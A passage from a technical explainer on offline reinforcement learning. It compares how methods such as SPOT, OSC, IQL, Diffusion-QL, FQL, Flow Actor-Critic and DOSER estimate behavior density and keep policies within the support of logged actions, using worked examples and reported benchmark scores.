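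$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal B}\bigl[-Q(s,\pi(s))-\lambda\log\hat\pi_\beta(\pi(s)|s)\bigr]$$

where $\pi(s)$ is a single action and a larger $\lambda$ is stricter. In practice, SPOT also divides the Q-value by its average size in the batch, so that the same $\lambda$ works for tasks with different reward scales.

To estimate the density, SPOT encodes the action with a CVAE and decodes it again. The *evidence lower bound* combines how well the decoder recovers the action with how unusual the latent numbers are:

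$$\log p(a|s)\ge\mathbb E_{z\sim q(z|a,s)}\bigl[\log p(a|s,z)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z|a,s)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's distribution, $p(z)$ is a standard normal distribution and $p(a|s,z)$ is the decoder's probability density for the action. Averaging over more latent samples can tighten the bound, but Wu and colleagues found that this did not improve performance and used one sample.

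Wu and colleagues compared SPOT with BCQ, BEAR, PLAS and TD3+BC by varying each method's strictness and plotting return against the density of the policy's actions. They defined constraint strength as the 5th percentile of the log-density, so 95% of the actions had a higher log-density. On three medium-replay datasets, SPOT had the best return at each level of strictness. BEAR satisfied only a loose constraint and performed poorly, which they take as evidence that an indirect penalty fails to exclude OOD actions.

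The comparison somewhat favors SPOT because it measures strictness with the kind of density model that SPOT trains against. Wu and colleagues left out BEAR's failed runs, and BEAR remained unstable when rerun with other random seeds. The results show that SPOT achieves a better tradeoff between density and return than the other methods, but the policies' true support remains unknown.

They also changed parts of SPOT individually. Adding up the D4RL scores for each version gives these totals:

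| Version | Nine running datasets | Six AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SPOT | 773.0 | 359.6 |
| Normal distribution instead of a CVAE | 740.3 | 295.8 |
| No scaling of Q-values | 793.8 | 348.6 |
| Random policy, no entropy bonus | 722.8 | 154.8 |
| Random policy with an entropy bonus (SAC) | 695.0 | 197.2 |

The CVAE helped overall, especially on AntMaze, although the normal distribution scored higher on Hopper medium (96.6 against 86.0). SPOT's performance also depends on TD3, its underlying actor-critic algorithm. The largest drops came from replacing TD3 with versions whose policy samples actions from a learned distribution. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a policy is more likely to produce actions whose values are overestimated, whereas TD3 outputs a single action and adds noise only in the Bellman target.

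SPOT also takes less compute to run than BCQ, because its trained actor selects actions without the behavior model or the critic. In Wu and colleagues' timing test, SPOT was more than twice as fast.

### A penalty that ignores density inside the support

SPOT starts from a support constraint, but its penalty still favors common actions over rare ones inside the support. In the earlier example, the operators choose a poor action 90% of the time and a good one 10%, and the good one is better by 0.1. The actions' log-probabilities differ by $\ln 9$, about 2.2. With $\lambda=0.05$, the penalty lowers the good action's score by 0.11 relative to the poor one's, which outweighs its 0.1 advantage, so SPOT always takes the poor action. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.04 is enough to make SPOT always take the good one.

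Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate the problem on a grid where the agent can move only right or down and must follow a zigzag path. They designed the behavior policy to choose the correct move less often as the agent approached the goal. A KL-penalized method also became less likely to choose the correct move. SPOT did well while the correct move was fairly common, then failed as its penalty increasingly favored the wrong one.

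Their method, Only Support Constraint (OSC), gives every action above a density threshold $\epsilon$ the same bonus. The actor minimizes

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal B,\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[-Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathbb 1\bigl(\log\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)>\log\epsilon\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $\mathbb 1$ is an indicator, as in IQL's loss. Raising $\epsilon$ shrinks the permitted set, while raising $\lambda$ increases the cost of leaving it. With a threshold of 1%, both actions in the 90–10 example get the full bonus, so OSC prefers the good one whatever the value of $\lambda$.

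Such a sharp boundary requires a more accurate density estimate. If the estimated log-density is off by 0.2, SPOT's penalty changes by $0.2\lambda$, but OSC's penalty may change by the full $\lambda$ for an action near the threshold. Gao and colleagues therefore replace the CVAE with a diffusion model. They add noise to an action, have the model predict the noise, and use the prediction error as an approximate negative log-density. OSC scored 65.6 on HalfCheetah medium and 100.9 on Hopper medium, compared with 58.4 and 86.0 for SPOT. Because OSC changes both the penalty and the density model, we can't tell from these scores how much each contributed.

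The indicator also gives the actor no gradient, so OSC replaces it with a steep sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. This curve is nearly flat far from the threshold. Its slope five units from the midpoint is about 38 times smaller than at the midpoint, so the penalty may do little to correct an actor whose actions are well outside the support. The penalty also never exceeds $\lambda$. If $\lambda=0.3$ and the critic overrates the fast swing by 0.5, the swing still scores higher under OSC than an equally good supported action. SPOT's penalty, by contrast, keeps growing as the estimated density falls.

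## Data from several behaviors and the untried actions between them

Suppose a dataset contains steering commands from drivers passing an obstacle in the middle of the road. Half the drivers steer left, with commands clustered around −1, and half steer right, with commands clustered around +1. Each cluster, or *mode*, has a standard deviation of 0.1. Nobody steers straight ahead (0). Many methods meant to keep an agent within the data would still push it towards 0, because they model behavior with a single normal (Gaussian) distribution, which has only one peak.

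### One Gaussian for two clusters

The usual way to fit a Gaussian is maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and standard deviation that make the logged actions most probable. These are the mean and standard deviation of the data, here 0 and $\sqrt{1+0.1^2}\approx 1.005$.

| Action | True density | Density under the fitted Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0, which no driver tried | about $10^{-21}$ | 0.40 |
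| 1, the center of the right-hand cluster | 2.0 | 0.24 |

Under the fitted model, the crash is more typical than either way around the obstacle. A detector with a threshold of 0.3 would accept the crash and reject the centers of both clusters. About 71% of the model's samples are more than 0.3 away from both centers, compared with 0.3% of the logged actions. More data would not help because the model's parameters are already the best possible for a single Gaussian.

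An agent can hit the obstacle for two separate reasons. The behavior model may misrepresent the data, as this one does, or the learned policy may be unable to represent more than one mode. Correcting one fault doesn't correct the other. Even if a policy can represent several modes, a penalty from the Gaussian model still favors actions near 0. TD3+BC has no behavior model, but its policy outputs one action per state, and its cloning term is the squared distance to the logged action, which is smallest on average at 0.

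A policy with a single mode can still be good if training puts that mode on one of the two clusters of actions rather than between them. For example, a driver who always passes on the right is safe.

### Forward and reverse KL

For a Gaussian policy, this depends on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. *Forward KL* is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the behavior policy's actions. *Reverse KL* is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$, which averages over the learned policy's actions. For the drivers, they rank two candidate policies in opposite ways:

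| Learned policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1.005 | 1.6 | 18 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.1 | 99 | 0.69 |

Forward KL is large if the policy gives very low density to any common logged action, so the policy has to spread over both clusters and the gap between them. Minimizing forward KL is the same as maximum likelihood. Reverse KL is large if the policy takes actions that are rare in the data, but ignoring the left-hand cluster entirely raises it by only $\ln 2\approx 0.69$.

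Reverse KL has two weaknesses. It needs an accurate behavior model, because if $\pi_\beta$ is the single Gaussian, reverse KL also favors the wide policy centered on 0. It can trap a policy in the worse mode. If the policy starts at the left mode and the right mode is better, small updates have to move it across the gap, where a policy of the same width centered on 0 has a reverse KL of about 43.

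Weighted behavior cloning, which IQL uses to obtain its policy, has the problem of forward KL because it also maximizes the likelihood of logged actions. If the critic rates passing on the right higher by $\Delta$, and the weights are proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, the fitted Gaussian has mean

$$\tanh(\beta\Delta/2)$$

Kostrikov and colleagues use $\beta=3$ for the running tasks and $\beta=10$ for AntMaze. For $\Delta=0.2$, these settings give means of 0.29 and 0.76. The larger mean is still 2.4 standard deviations short of the cluster's center. If both sides are equally good, the mean is 0 for any $\beta$.

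Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023), in *IDQL*, show that this policy also differs from the one whose values IQL's critic learns. They prove that the values from expectile regression belong to an implicit policy, which is the behavior policy with weight $\tau$ on actions better than $V(s)$ and $1-\tau$ on worse ones. For the drivers, $\tau=0.9$ gives an implicit policy that passes on the better side 90% of the time and on the other side 10%. A Gaussian fitted to that policy has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.61, so it often steers into the gap. IQL trains its critic without using the actor's actions, so steering into the gap does not lower the critic's values. In a test with three clusters of actions, they found that a Gaussian actor misrepresented the implicit policy at every value of $\beta$ they tried.

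### MMD between two clusters

BEAR's MMD constraint can also favor actions in the gap between behaviors. *BRAC+* (Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna, 2021) reports an example with action clusters at −2 and 2, where a narrow Gaussian policy minimizes the MMD when its mean is near 0, even though there are almost no data there.

Whether this happens depends on the kernel. To see why, treat the drivers' clusters as single points and compare a policy that always takes action 0 with one that always takes action 1. For the kernel $\exp(-d^2/2w^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two actions and $w$ is the kernel's width, the squared MMD is:

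| Kernel width $w$ | Always 0 | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.50 |

With the wider kernel, the crash counts as fairly similar to all the logged actions, while passing on the right is identical to half of them and very different from the rest. The narrower kernel ranks the two policies correctly. A Laplacian kernel, $\exp(-d/w)$, also does so at any width, which is odd because Zhang and colleagues name that kernel in their illustration. However, a Laplacian kernel can still rate the midpoint between two unequal clusters above the smaller cluster.

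Their experiments fit the idea that MMD works poorly on data with several modes. They trained the same algorithm with either MMD or an upper bound on the reverse KL, computed from a CVAE. The two performed about equally well on Hopper's random and medium-replay data, and KL was slightly better on the medium data for HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On the medium-expert data for those two robots, which mix two policies, MMD fell far behind KL and did no better than behavior cloning. These results are learning curves from three seeds.

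BRAC+ scored lower than CQL on random data for HalfCheetah (29.7 against 35.4) and Walker2d (2.3 against 7.0). Zhang and colleagues suggest that such data contain several separate modes and that the KL penalty can keep the policy in a poor mode.

### Why a CVAE may not be enough

BCQ, PLAS and SPOT use a CVAE, which can represent several modes. In *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022) tested whether it does so in practice. They generated 10,000 two-dimensional actions in four tight clusters at the top, bottom, left and right of a square. Their CVAE found all four clusters but also put high density between them, and with some random seeds it missed one.

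When each cluster had a different average reward, BCQ placed most of its actions near the square's four corners, where its CVAE wrongly proposed them. TD3+BC failed to settle on the best cluster, and BEAR scattered its actions almost at random. BCQ failed because it relied on a poor behavior model, and TD3+BC failed because its policy cannot represent several clusters.

### How diffusion and flow models separate the modes

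A diffusion model learns to remove noise from actions. During training, it takes a logged action $a$, mixes in random noise $\varepsilon$ at level $i$ and predicts that noise:

$$L_d(\theta)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta\bigl(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,a+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\varepsilon,\;s,\;i\bigr)\bigr\|^2\Bigr]$$

where $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network and $\bar\alpha_i$ falls as the noise level rises. To generate an action, the model starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise over several steps. A flow model, such as the decoder in LASER, instead predicts the direction from the noise to the action.

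Diffusion and flow models both train on the kind of squared error that made TD3+BC's policy average the clusters, but they can avoid averaging because they revise their prediction at every step. In the example of drivers who steer left or right, a flow model starts with a random number $z$ that carries no information about which side to take. Its best prediction is therefore the direction to the average action, 0. After a small step, a point to the right of 0 is slightly more likely to have come from a right-hand action, so the next prediction points further right. If the steps are too large, the point ends up near 0 before this can happen.

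The effect of the step count can be calculated exactly for a perfectly trained flow model, again treating each cluster as a point:

| Number of steps | Generated actions between −0.7 and 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.02% |

Chae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern with four clusters. Ten steps were enough for their flow model, but fewer produced clearly worse samples. A diffusion model did well with 50 steps but less well with ten. A CVAE again produced a noticeable number of samples outside the clusters.

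### Steering samples towards high values

A model that reproduces the drivers' behavior passes on each side half the time, even if one side is better. To improve on the data, a method has to use the critic to steer the model.

Diffusion-QL, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, trains a single diffusion model to imitate the data and maximize the Q-value together:

$$L(\theta)=L_d(\theta)-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal B,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

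Diffusion-QL passes the gradient of $Q$ back through every denoising step. On the four clusters with rewards, it settled on the best one. It averaged 88.0 on nine D4RL running datasets, compared with 77.0 for IQL and 75.3 for TD3+BC.

To check how much the diffusion model itself contributed, Wang and colleagues swapped it for a CVAE. They report these average scores on the three medium-expert datasets:

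| Use of the critic | CVAE | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| None (behavior cloning) | 79.9 | 85.9 |
| Selection and small shifts, as in BCQ | 105.1 | 106.0 |
| Gradient of $Q$, as in Diffusion-QL | 76.6 | 106.9 |

The choice of model made little difference with BCQ's procedure, which limits how far an action can move from a sample, but it made a large difference with the unrestricted gradient. Most of that large difference comes from HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the CVAE's Walker2d result was very uncertain (50.5 ± 38.2). The scores are also indirect evidence about modes, because medium-expert data come from two policies, but the actions in a given state form two clusters only where both policies visit similar states.

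IDQL, from Hansen-Estruch and colleagues, trains IQL's critic separately from a diffusion model, which learns by behavior cloning. To act, it draws several actions from the diffusion model and takes the one with the highest Q-value, much as EMaQ does. The researchers chose this approach partly because weighting the diffusion loss by advantage did not help. They note that very flexible models can learn to make every training action likely, whatever its weight.

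IDQL totaled 474.6 on six AntMaze datasets, compared with 378.0 for IQL and 418.5 for Diffusion-QL. On the running tasks it scored 739.2, above IQL (692.4) but below Diffusion-QL (791.2). Diffusion-QL depended more on tuning. With only one hyperparameter tuned per method for each group of tasks, its AntMaze total fell to 216.4, while IDQL's was 439.3.

*Flow Q-Learning* (2025) introduced a method, FQL, that avoids sending the critic's gradient through the many steps of a flow model. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes gradients sent through those steps as often unstable and computationally demanding. In the drivers example above, changing the ten-step flow model's initial noise from 0 to 0.0001 moves the final action from 0 to about 0.42. Sending a gradient back through the model multiplies together the same sensitivities that produce this jump.

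FQL trains a multi-step flow model only to imitate the data. It then trains a separate policy that turns noise into an action in one step, with the objective

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_{s,z}\Bigl[Q\bigl(s,a_\theta(s,z)\bigr)-\lambda\,\bigl\|a_\theta(s,z)-a_\psi(s,z)\bigr\|^2\Bigr]$$

where $a_\theta$ is the one-step policy's action and $a_\psi$ the flow model's. Learning to copy another model's output in this way is called *distillation*. Both models receive the same $z$, so the one-step policy has a single target for each input and need not average the clusters, even though the penalty is a squared distance.

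### How steering brings unsupported actions back

Each of these methods can still choose an action in the gap if the critic overrates it. Diffusion-QL runs this risk with few denoising steps. In the test with four clusters, some of its actions ended up near areas without data when it used two steps, but not when it used 50. Wang and colleagues use five steps for D4RL to save computation.

IDQL's risk comes from outliers among the actions it samples. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues found that a plain network produced many outliers on simple two-dimensional data, and that a larger network and larger training batches did not remove them all. They warn that the critic may give these outliers falsely high values. With the plain network, drawing more samples lowered IDQL's scores, especially on AntMaze. With a residual network and LayerNorm, which produced fewer outliers, drawing more samples raised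 scores on the running tasks and had little effect on AntMaze.

FQL's squared distance does not distinguish between actions inside and outside the support. Suppose the flow model maps some $z$ to −1, but passing on the right is better. Moving the one-step policy's action to +1, which is in the support, incurs a penalty of $4\lambda$, while moving it to 0, which is untried, incurs only $\lambda$. With a small $\lambda$, the action can move to 0 if that action is overrated, while a large $\lambda$ keeps it on the left.

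Chae and colleagues showed this tradeoff with a one-dimensional task. They placed 80% of the logged actions around 0.5, where the true value is 10, and 20% around −0.3, where it is about 18. FQL chose actions outside the data whose values were overestimated when the penalty was weak, and mostly imitated the common but worse actions when it was strong.

The Flow Actor-Critic paper also tested FQL by drawing 1, 10, 30 or 50 actions from its trained one-step policy and taking the one that the critic rated highest. Performance fell considerably as the number of candidates grew. More candidates shouldn't hurt performance if the critic is accurate, so the paper concludes that the policy's samples include unsupported actions whose values the critic overestimates. Flow Actor-Critic uses the same kind of policy but also lowers the critic's estimates for actions to which the flow model assigns a low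 density. Its performance stayed about the same with more candidates.

Even with an accurate flow model, a policy that chooses the latent input, as LASER's does, can produce untried actions between the behaviors. The model's output changes continuously from left-hand to right-hand actions as $z$ increases, so some values of $z$ must produce the actions in between. In the ten-step example, only values within about 0.0002 of 0 do so. Random sampling almost never finds them, but a policy that follows the critic's gradient could. LASER's entropy bonus discourages this, because a policy confined to such a narrow range of inputs would have very low entropy.

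### Results from 2025 and 2026

Chae and colleagues compared many of these methods on the same benchmarks. Their average scores suggest that a more flexible policy often helps, but not reliably:

| Method | Policy | OGBench, 50 tasks | D4RL running, 9 datasets | D4RL AntMaze, 6 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Gaussian | 23.4 | 77.0 | 63.0 |
| ReBRAC | Gaussian | 31.0 | 88.5 | 76.9 |
| IDQL | Diffusion | 22.9 | 82.1 | 79.2 |
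| FQL | One-step flow | 43.6 | 71.8 | 83.5 |
| Flow Actor-Critic | One-step flow | 60.3 | 88.2 | 90.5 |

ReBRAC, which penalizes both the actor and the critic for departing from the data, outscored IDQL on OGBench and far outscored FQL on the running tasks. On Hopper medium-replay, for example, ReBRAC scored 98.1 and FQL 49.8. A flow policy trained by advantage-weighted cloning averaged only 16.1 on OGBench, less than IQL, which uses a Gaussian policy. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues likewise found that advantage weights did not improve their diffusion model.

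The clearest comparison is between FQL and Flow Actor-Critic, which use the same kind of actor and differ mainly in the critic's penalty. The penalty raised the average score by about 16 points on both OGBench and the running tasks, though Chae and colleagues had to tune another hyperparameter. So even with an actor that could represent the modes correctly, improving the critic still helped considerably.

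Other recent methods change how the policy generates actions or how the critic treats unsupported ones. *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (Nguyen, 2025) trains a one-step policy without distillation. The network learns the average direction over the whole path from noise to action, so a single step can reach a cluster instead of the midpoint between clusters. Nguyen reports that it beat Diffusion-QL by a large margin on D4RL. LASER, from Zhang and colleagues, had the best overall results among the flow methods they compared on 40 OGBench tasks, with the same hyperparameters throughout. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to detect unsupported actions. It lowers the critic's values for unsupported actions predicted to lead to an unfamiliar state, or to a worse state than the best supported action would, and gives the other unsupported actions a bonus.

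## Where learned behavior densities misjudge support

SPOT and similar methods estimate an action's density under the behavior policy to decide whether the action is supported. Mao and colleagues consider the accuracy of this estimate the main limit on support constraints. But even an exact density can be a poor measure of support, because the behavior policy's most common action in one state may have a lower density than a very rare action in another.

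### Models that are too simple or too flexible

A model that is too simple, such as the single Gaussian fitted to the drivers' two clusters, puts density in the wrong places no matter how much data it is fitted to. A more flexible model can represent both clusters, but it can also assign high density where there are no data.

Suppose the operators' commands to the seven-joint arm form one cluster, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each joint. The density at its center is about 16,000. Suppose a flexible model takes 1% of its probability from this cluster and spreads it evenly over a cube with sides of 0.1 that contains no logged actions. The density inside the cube is $0.01/0.1^7 = 100{,}000$, so any threshold low enough to accept the center of the cluster also accepts the whole cube. Yet this mistake lowers the log-likelihood of each logged action by only $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$, so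 maximum-likelihood training barely penalizes it and a test on held-out logged actions would barely reveal it.

In *Beyond Penalization*, the paper on the diffusion-based method from the end of the last section, Wang and colleagues cite evidence of this problem outside reinforcement learning. They report that studies from 2018 found that variational autoencoders and Glow, a flow model, often gave unfamiliar inputs higher likelihoods than familiar ones.

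### Mistaking a bound for a density

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) that SPOT uses falls short of its CVAE's log-density by

$$\log p(a|s) - \mathrm{ELBO}(s,a) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z|a,s)\,\|\,p(z|a,s)\bigr)$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution over latent numbers and $p(z|a,s)$ is the distribution the encoder should have found. This gap can differ between actions, so the bound can rank them wrongly. If two actions have log-densities of −1 and −2 and gaps of 3 and 0.5, their bounds are −4 and −2.5, and the less likely action looks more likely.

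The bound never exceeds the model's log-density, so using it in place of the log-density with a fixed threshold can only lead to more rejected actions. But if a method sets its threshold from the bounds of logged actions, loose bounds on those actions lower the threshold, and unsupported actions with tighter bounds can pass.

Chae and colleagues tested this on the four-cluster data they used to compare samples. The CVAE's bound looked quite different from the true density. The diffusion model's bound barely separated the four clusters, even with the 50 denoising steps that gave good samples. So a model can imitate the operators well and still be poor at detecting actions they would not take. The flow model's density was close to the true one.

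### How flow models give a density

A flow model turns noise into actions by stretching some regions and squeezing others. If it squeezes an interval to a tenth of its length, the same probability fills a tenth of the space and the density is ten times as high. Flow Actor-Critic adds up these changes along the path from noise to action:

$$\log\hat\pi_\beta(a|s) = \log p_0(z) - \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot v(a_u,u;s)\,du$$

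where $z$ is the noise that the flow turns into $a$, $p_0$ is the density of the noise, and $a_u$ is the point reached at time $u$. The divergence $\nabla\!\cdot v$ measures how fast neighboring paths spread apart. The formula gives the model's exact density, although in their four-cluster test Chae and colleagues approximated the integral with ten steps.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had already used a flow for this purpose. Their method, CPED, uses a *normalizing flow*, a stack of invertible layers designed to make the stretching factor cheap to compute. CPED trains the flow together with a second network, the *discriminator*, which tries to tell generated samples from logged ones. The loss is

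$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GAN}}(\theta,\phi)-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal B}\bigl[\log p_\theta\bigr]$$

where $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the parameters of the flow and the discriminator. The first term is the loss of a generative adversarial network (GAN), and the second is ordinary maximum likelihood.

The CPED paper argues that the maximum likelihood and adversarial terms make up for each other's weaknesses. Maximum likelihood tends to spread probability over every mode, even minor ones, and works poorly when the model cannot match the data. Adversarial training alone can give poor likelihoods and miss modes. In the cube example, 1% of the generated actions would come from the cube, so a discriminator could learn to recognize them, and the flow would have to move that probability elsewhere.

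CPED is meant to accept likely actions that happen to be missing from the log. Its reported returns on standard tasks are higher than those of existing methods, but returns don't measure how accurate the learned density was.

In Flow Actor-Critic, the weight of the critic's penalty is

$$w(s,a)=\max\bigl(0,\;1-\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)/\epsilon\bigr)$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$, an action with density 0.025 gets a weight of 0.75, and any action with a density of at least 0.1 gets no penalty. Unlike SPOT's penalty, this one ignores differences in density above the threshold. Below the threshold, the penalty increases gradually as density falls, which allows for some error in the flow model.

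### One threshold for two different states

Suppose operators' actions follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 in one state and 0.01 in another. We know both densities exactly and accept any action whose density is at least 0.1.

| | Wide state | Narrow state |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.01 |
| Highest density | 0.40 | 39.9 |
| Accepted distance from the mean | 1.66 | 0.035 |
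| The same distance in standard deviations | 1.66 | 3.46 |
| Logged actions rejected | 9.6% | 0.05% |

The threshold rejects almost a tenth of the operators' actions in the wide state and almost none in the narrow one. Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. An action three standard deviations from the mean in the narrow state has a density of 0.44, which is above the highest density in the wide state, so any shared threshold that rejects this rare action also rejects everything the operators do in the wide state.

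A common way to choose the threshold is to reject a fixed percentage of logged actions. If the two states are equally common, a threshold of about 0.027 rejects 1% of actions overall, but 2% in the wide state and 0.01% in the narrow one. Rejecting 1% in each would require a threshold of 0.014 in the wide state and 1.4 in the narrow one. With continuous states, there is rarely enough data to set a separate threshold for every state.

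Chae and colleagues offer two ways to set the density threshold in Flow Actor-Critic. The first uses the lowest estimated density of any action in the dataset, so it accepts every logged action. They recommend it for data that cover many states with little variety in the actions, but a single highly unusual action can lower the threshold everywhere. The second sets the threshold from the logged actions in the current training batch, which they recommend when the data cover few states but contain varied actions.

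### Rescaling can reverse the order

Density is probability per unit of action, so it depends on the action's units. Changing a joint command from radians to degrees divides every density by 57.3. The actions keep the same order, but a fixed density threshold can now reject actions it previously accepted.

A nonlinear change can also reverse the order. Many policies produce an unlimited number $u$ and squash it into the permitted range with $a=\tanh(u)$. The density of the squashed action is

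$$p(a)=\frac{p(u)}{1-a^2}$$

because the function squeezes values together near the ends of the range. If $u$ has a standard normal distribution, the densities of two actions are:

| Action before squashing | Action after squashing | Density before | Density after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.905 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

The first action looks three times as likely as the second before squashing, but the second looks almost twice as likely as the first afterwards, even though the robot and the data are the same. A smooth, invertible rescaling does not change whether a density is zero or positive, but it can change which actions pass a positive threshold. It does not change the ratio of two policies' densities at the same action, because it multiplies both by the same factor, so the KL divergence between the policies does not have this problem.

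### DOSER's detector

In *Beyond Penalization*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, Wang and colleagues call their method DOSER. It uses a diffusion model but avoids the likelihood bound. To score an action, DOSER adds random noise, asks the model to recover the original action in one step, and measures the error:

$$\mathcal E(s,a)=\bigl\|\,a-D(a+\sigma\varepsilon,\;\sigma,\;s)\,\bigr\|$$

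where $D$ is the denoising network, $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\sigma$ is the noise level. The idea is that the network learns to move noisy actions back towards logged ones, so it recovers familiar actions well and unfamiliar actions badly. DOSER flags an action if its error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data. (A second diffusion model does the same for states, which helps DOSER decide how to treat the flagged actions.)

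The noise level matters. For the drivers who steer to −1 or +1, we can calculate the output of a perfect denoiser, again treating each cluster as a point. These are the median errors:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Passing on the right (1) | Driving into the obstacle (0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | less than 0.001 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

With moderate noise, the denoiser moves the crash to one side or the other, so the crash's error is large. Heavy noise hides which side an action came from, so the denoiser returns something close to the average action, 0, and the crash has the smaller error. DOSER draws its noise level at random from a distribution centered on 0.5, with a minimum of 0.02 and a maximum of 80. Wang and colleagues argue that using several noise levels makes detection more robust, but the heaviest levels give misleading scores in this example.

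Reconstruction error doesn't remove the problem of a shared threshold either. In the example with a wide and a narrow state, a perfect denoiser at a noise level of 0.5 has typical errors of 0.45 in the wide state and 0.01 in the narrow one. The 99th percentile of the error over both states is 1.04. With that threshold, DOSER would flag an action in the narrow state only if it were about 104 standard deviations from the mean. The density threshold that rejects the same 1% of logged actions would reject it at 3.8 standard deviations.

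Wang and colleagues vary the percentile by dataset. They use the 99th for the medium and medium-replay data, the 80th for the HalfCheetah and Hopper medium-expert data, and the 60th for one of the Adroit datasets. At the 80th percentile, the detector flags a fifth of the logged actions, and at the 60th it flags two-fifths. They explain that narrow data need a stricter threshold to catch unsupported actions, while a strict threshold on varied data would reject too many supported ones. The percentile therefore sets how cautious the method is and does not estimate where the support ends.

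### How well DOSER detects unfamiliar actions

Wang and colleagues first tested the detector on a task with one-dimensional states and actions. An agent at a position between −10 and 10 takes steps of up to 1 in either direction, and its reward is higher the closer it is to 0. They created two datasets of 500,000 transitions by adding noise to the best action, up to 0.05 for the expert data and up to 0.5 for the medium data. They compared DOSER with three other detectors:

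- An ensemble of five networks, which flags an action when their predictions disagree.
- Dropout, which runs one network 20 times with random units switched off and flags an action when the outputs vary.
- A CVAE, which flags an action when it reconstructs the action badly.

DOSER clearly separated familiar from unfamiliar actions on maps of all positions and steps. The ensemble often classified unfamiliar actions as familiar, and dropout was also unreliable. The CVAE did better than both but worse than DOSER.

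If each step just adds to the position, all five networks can learn the addition and agree even about steps absent from the data, which may explain the ensemble's failure. Their agreement would be justified, but it would not show whether the data included a given step. Wang and colleagues attribute the CVAE's weakness to its difficulty modeling several modes, but this task has only one best action at each position, so it does not test that explanation.

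They also measured detection accuracy on D4RL, though only for DOSER. They took 5,000 logged state-action pairs, added normal noise to the actions, and used a threshold at the 99th percentile:

| Standard deviation of the added noise | Altered actions flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 0.96 |
| 1 | 97% | 0.998 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.00 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered action gets a higher error than a randomly chosen logged one. It does not depend on the detector's threshold, so it can be 0.96 even though the detector missed 42% of the altered actions. The detector wrongly flagged 0.9% of the logged actions.

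This test is easy in one respect, because noise with a standard deviation of 5 puts nearly every action outside the −1 to 1 range that D4RL's running tasks accept. A learned policy stays within that range and shifts toward actions whose value the critic overestimates, and these may be much harder to detect than random noise.

Wang and colleagues also compared DOSER's detector with a CVAE detector on D4RL's running tasks and report that DOSER did better on every dataset. They seem to have judged the detectors by the returns of policies trained with them, although they present this as a comparison of detection, and they give no detection accuracy for the CVAE. A higher return could also come from a penalty that suits the task better.

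DOSER's other results suggest that the benefit for returns is uneven. When DOSER penalized all flagged actions equally, it averaged 91.6 on nine running datasets. Supported value regularization (SVR), which also penalizes unsupported actions uniformly but estimates the support with a CVAE, averaged 91.4. DOSER was ahead by 4.9 points on HalfCheetah medium and behind by 7.0 on Walker2d medium. The comparison is fairly well matched because DOSER's training code builds partly on SVR's, although the SVR scores come from earlier papers.

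### Does better detection give better policies?

Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, set out to answer this question. Their method, GORMPO, is *model-based*: it learns to predict the next state and reward, then trains the policy partly on simulated transitions. It reduces the predicted reward when the transition looks unfamiliar:

$$\tilde r=\hat r-\lambda\tanh\bigl(\max(\kappa-\log p(\hat s',a),\,0)\bigr)$$

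where $\hat r$ and $\hat s'$ are the predicted reward and next state. The threshold $\kappa$ is the 1st percentile of the log-densities on validation data. If the log-density is 0.5 below the threshold, the penalty is $0.46\lambda$, and if it is 3 below, the penalty is almost $\lambda$.

GORMPO estimates the density of the next state and the action together, rather than the density of the action given the current state. A common action can therefore get a low density because it leads to a state that is rare in the dataset. The results are about detecting unfamiliar transitions, which is related to detecting unsupported actions but not the same.

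Tumay and colleagues compared five density models: a kernel density estimate (which adds up a small bump around each nearby data point), a variational autoencoder (VAE), a normalizing flow, a diffusion model, and a neural ODE (a continuous flow). To test detection, they added shifted noise to logged trajectories. They then removed 22–27.5% of the transitions from medium-expert datasets and trained policies on the rest.

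They added the penalty to two existing algorithms. MBPO has no safeguard against unfamiliar transitions, while MOBILE already lowers values where several learned dynamics models disagree. The table gives D4RL scores for MBPO first and MOBILE second, leaving out the kernel estimate:

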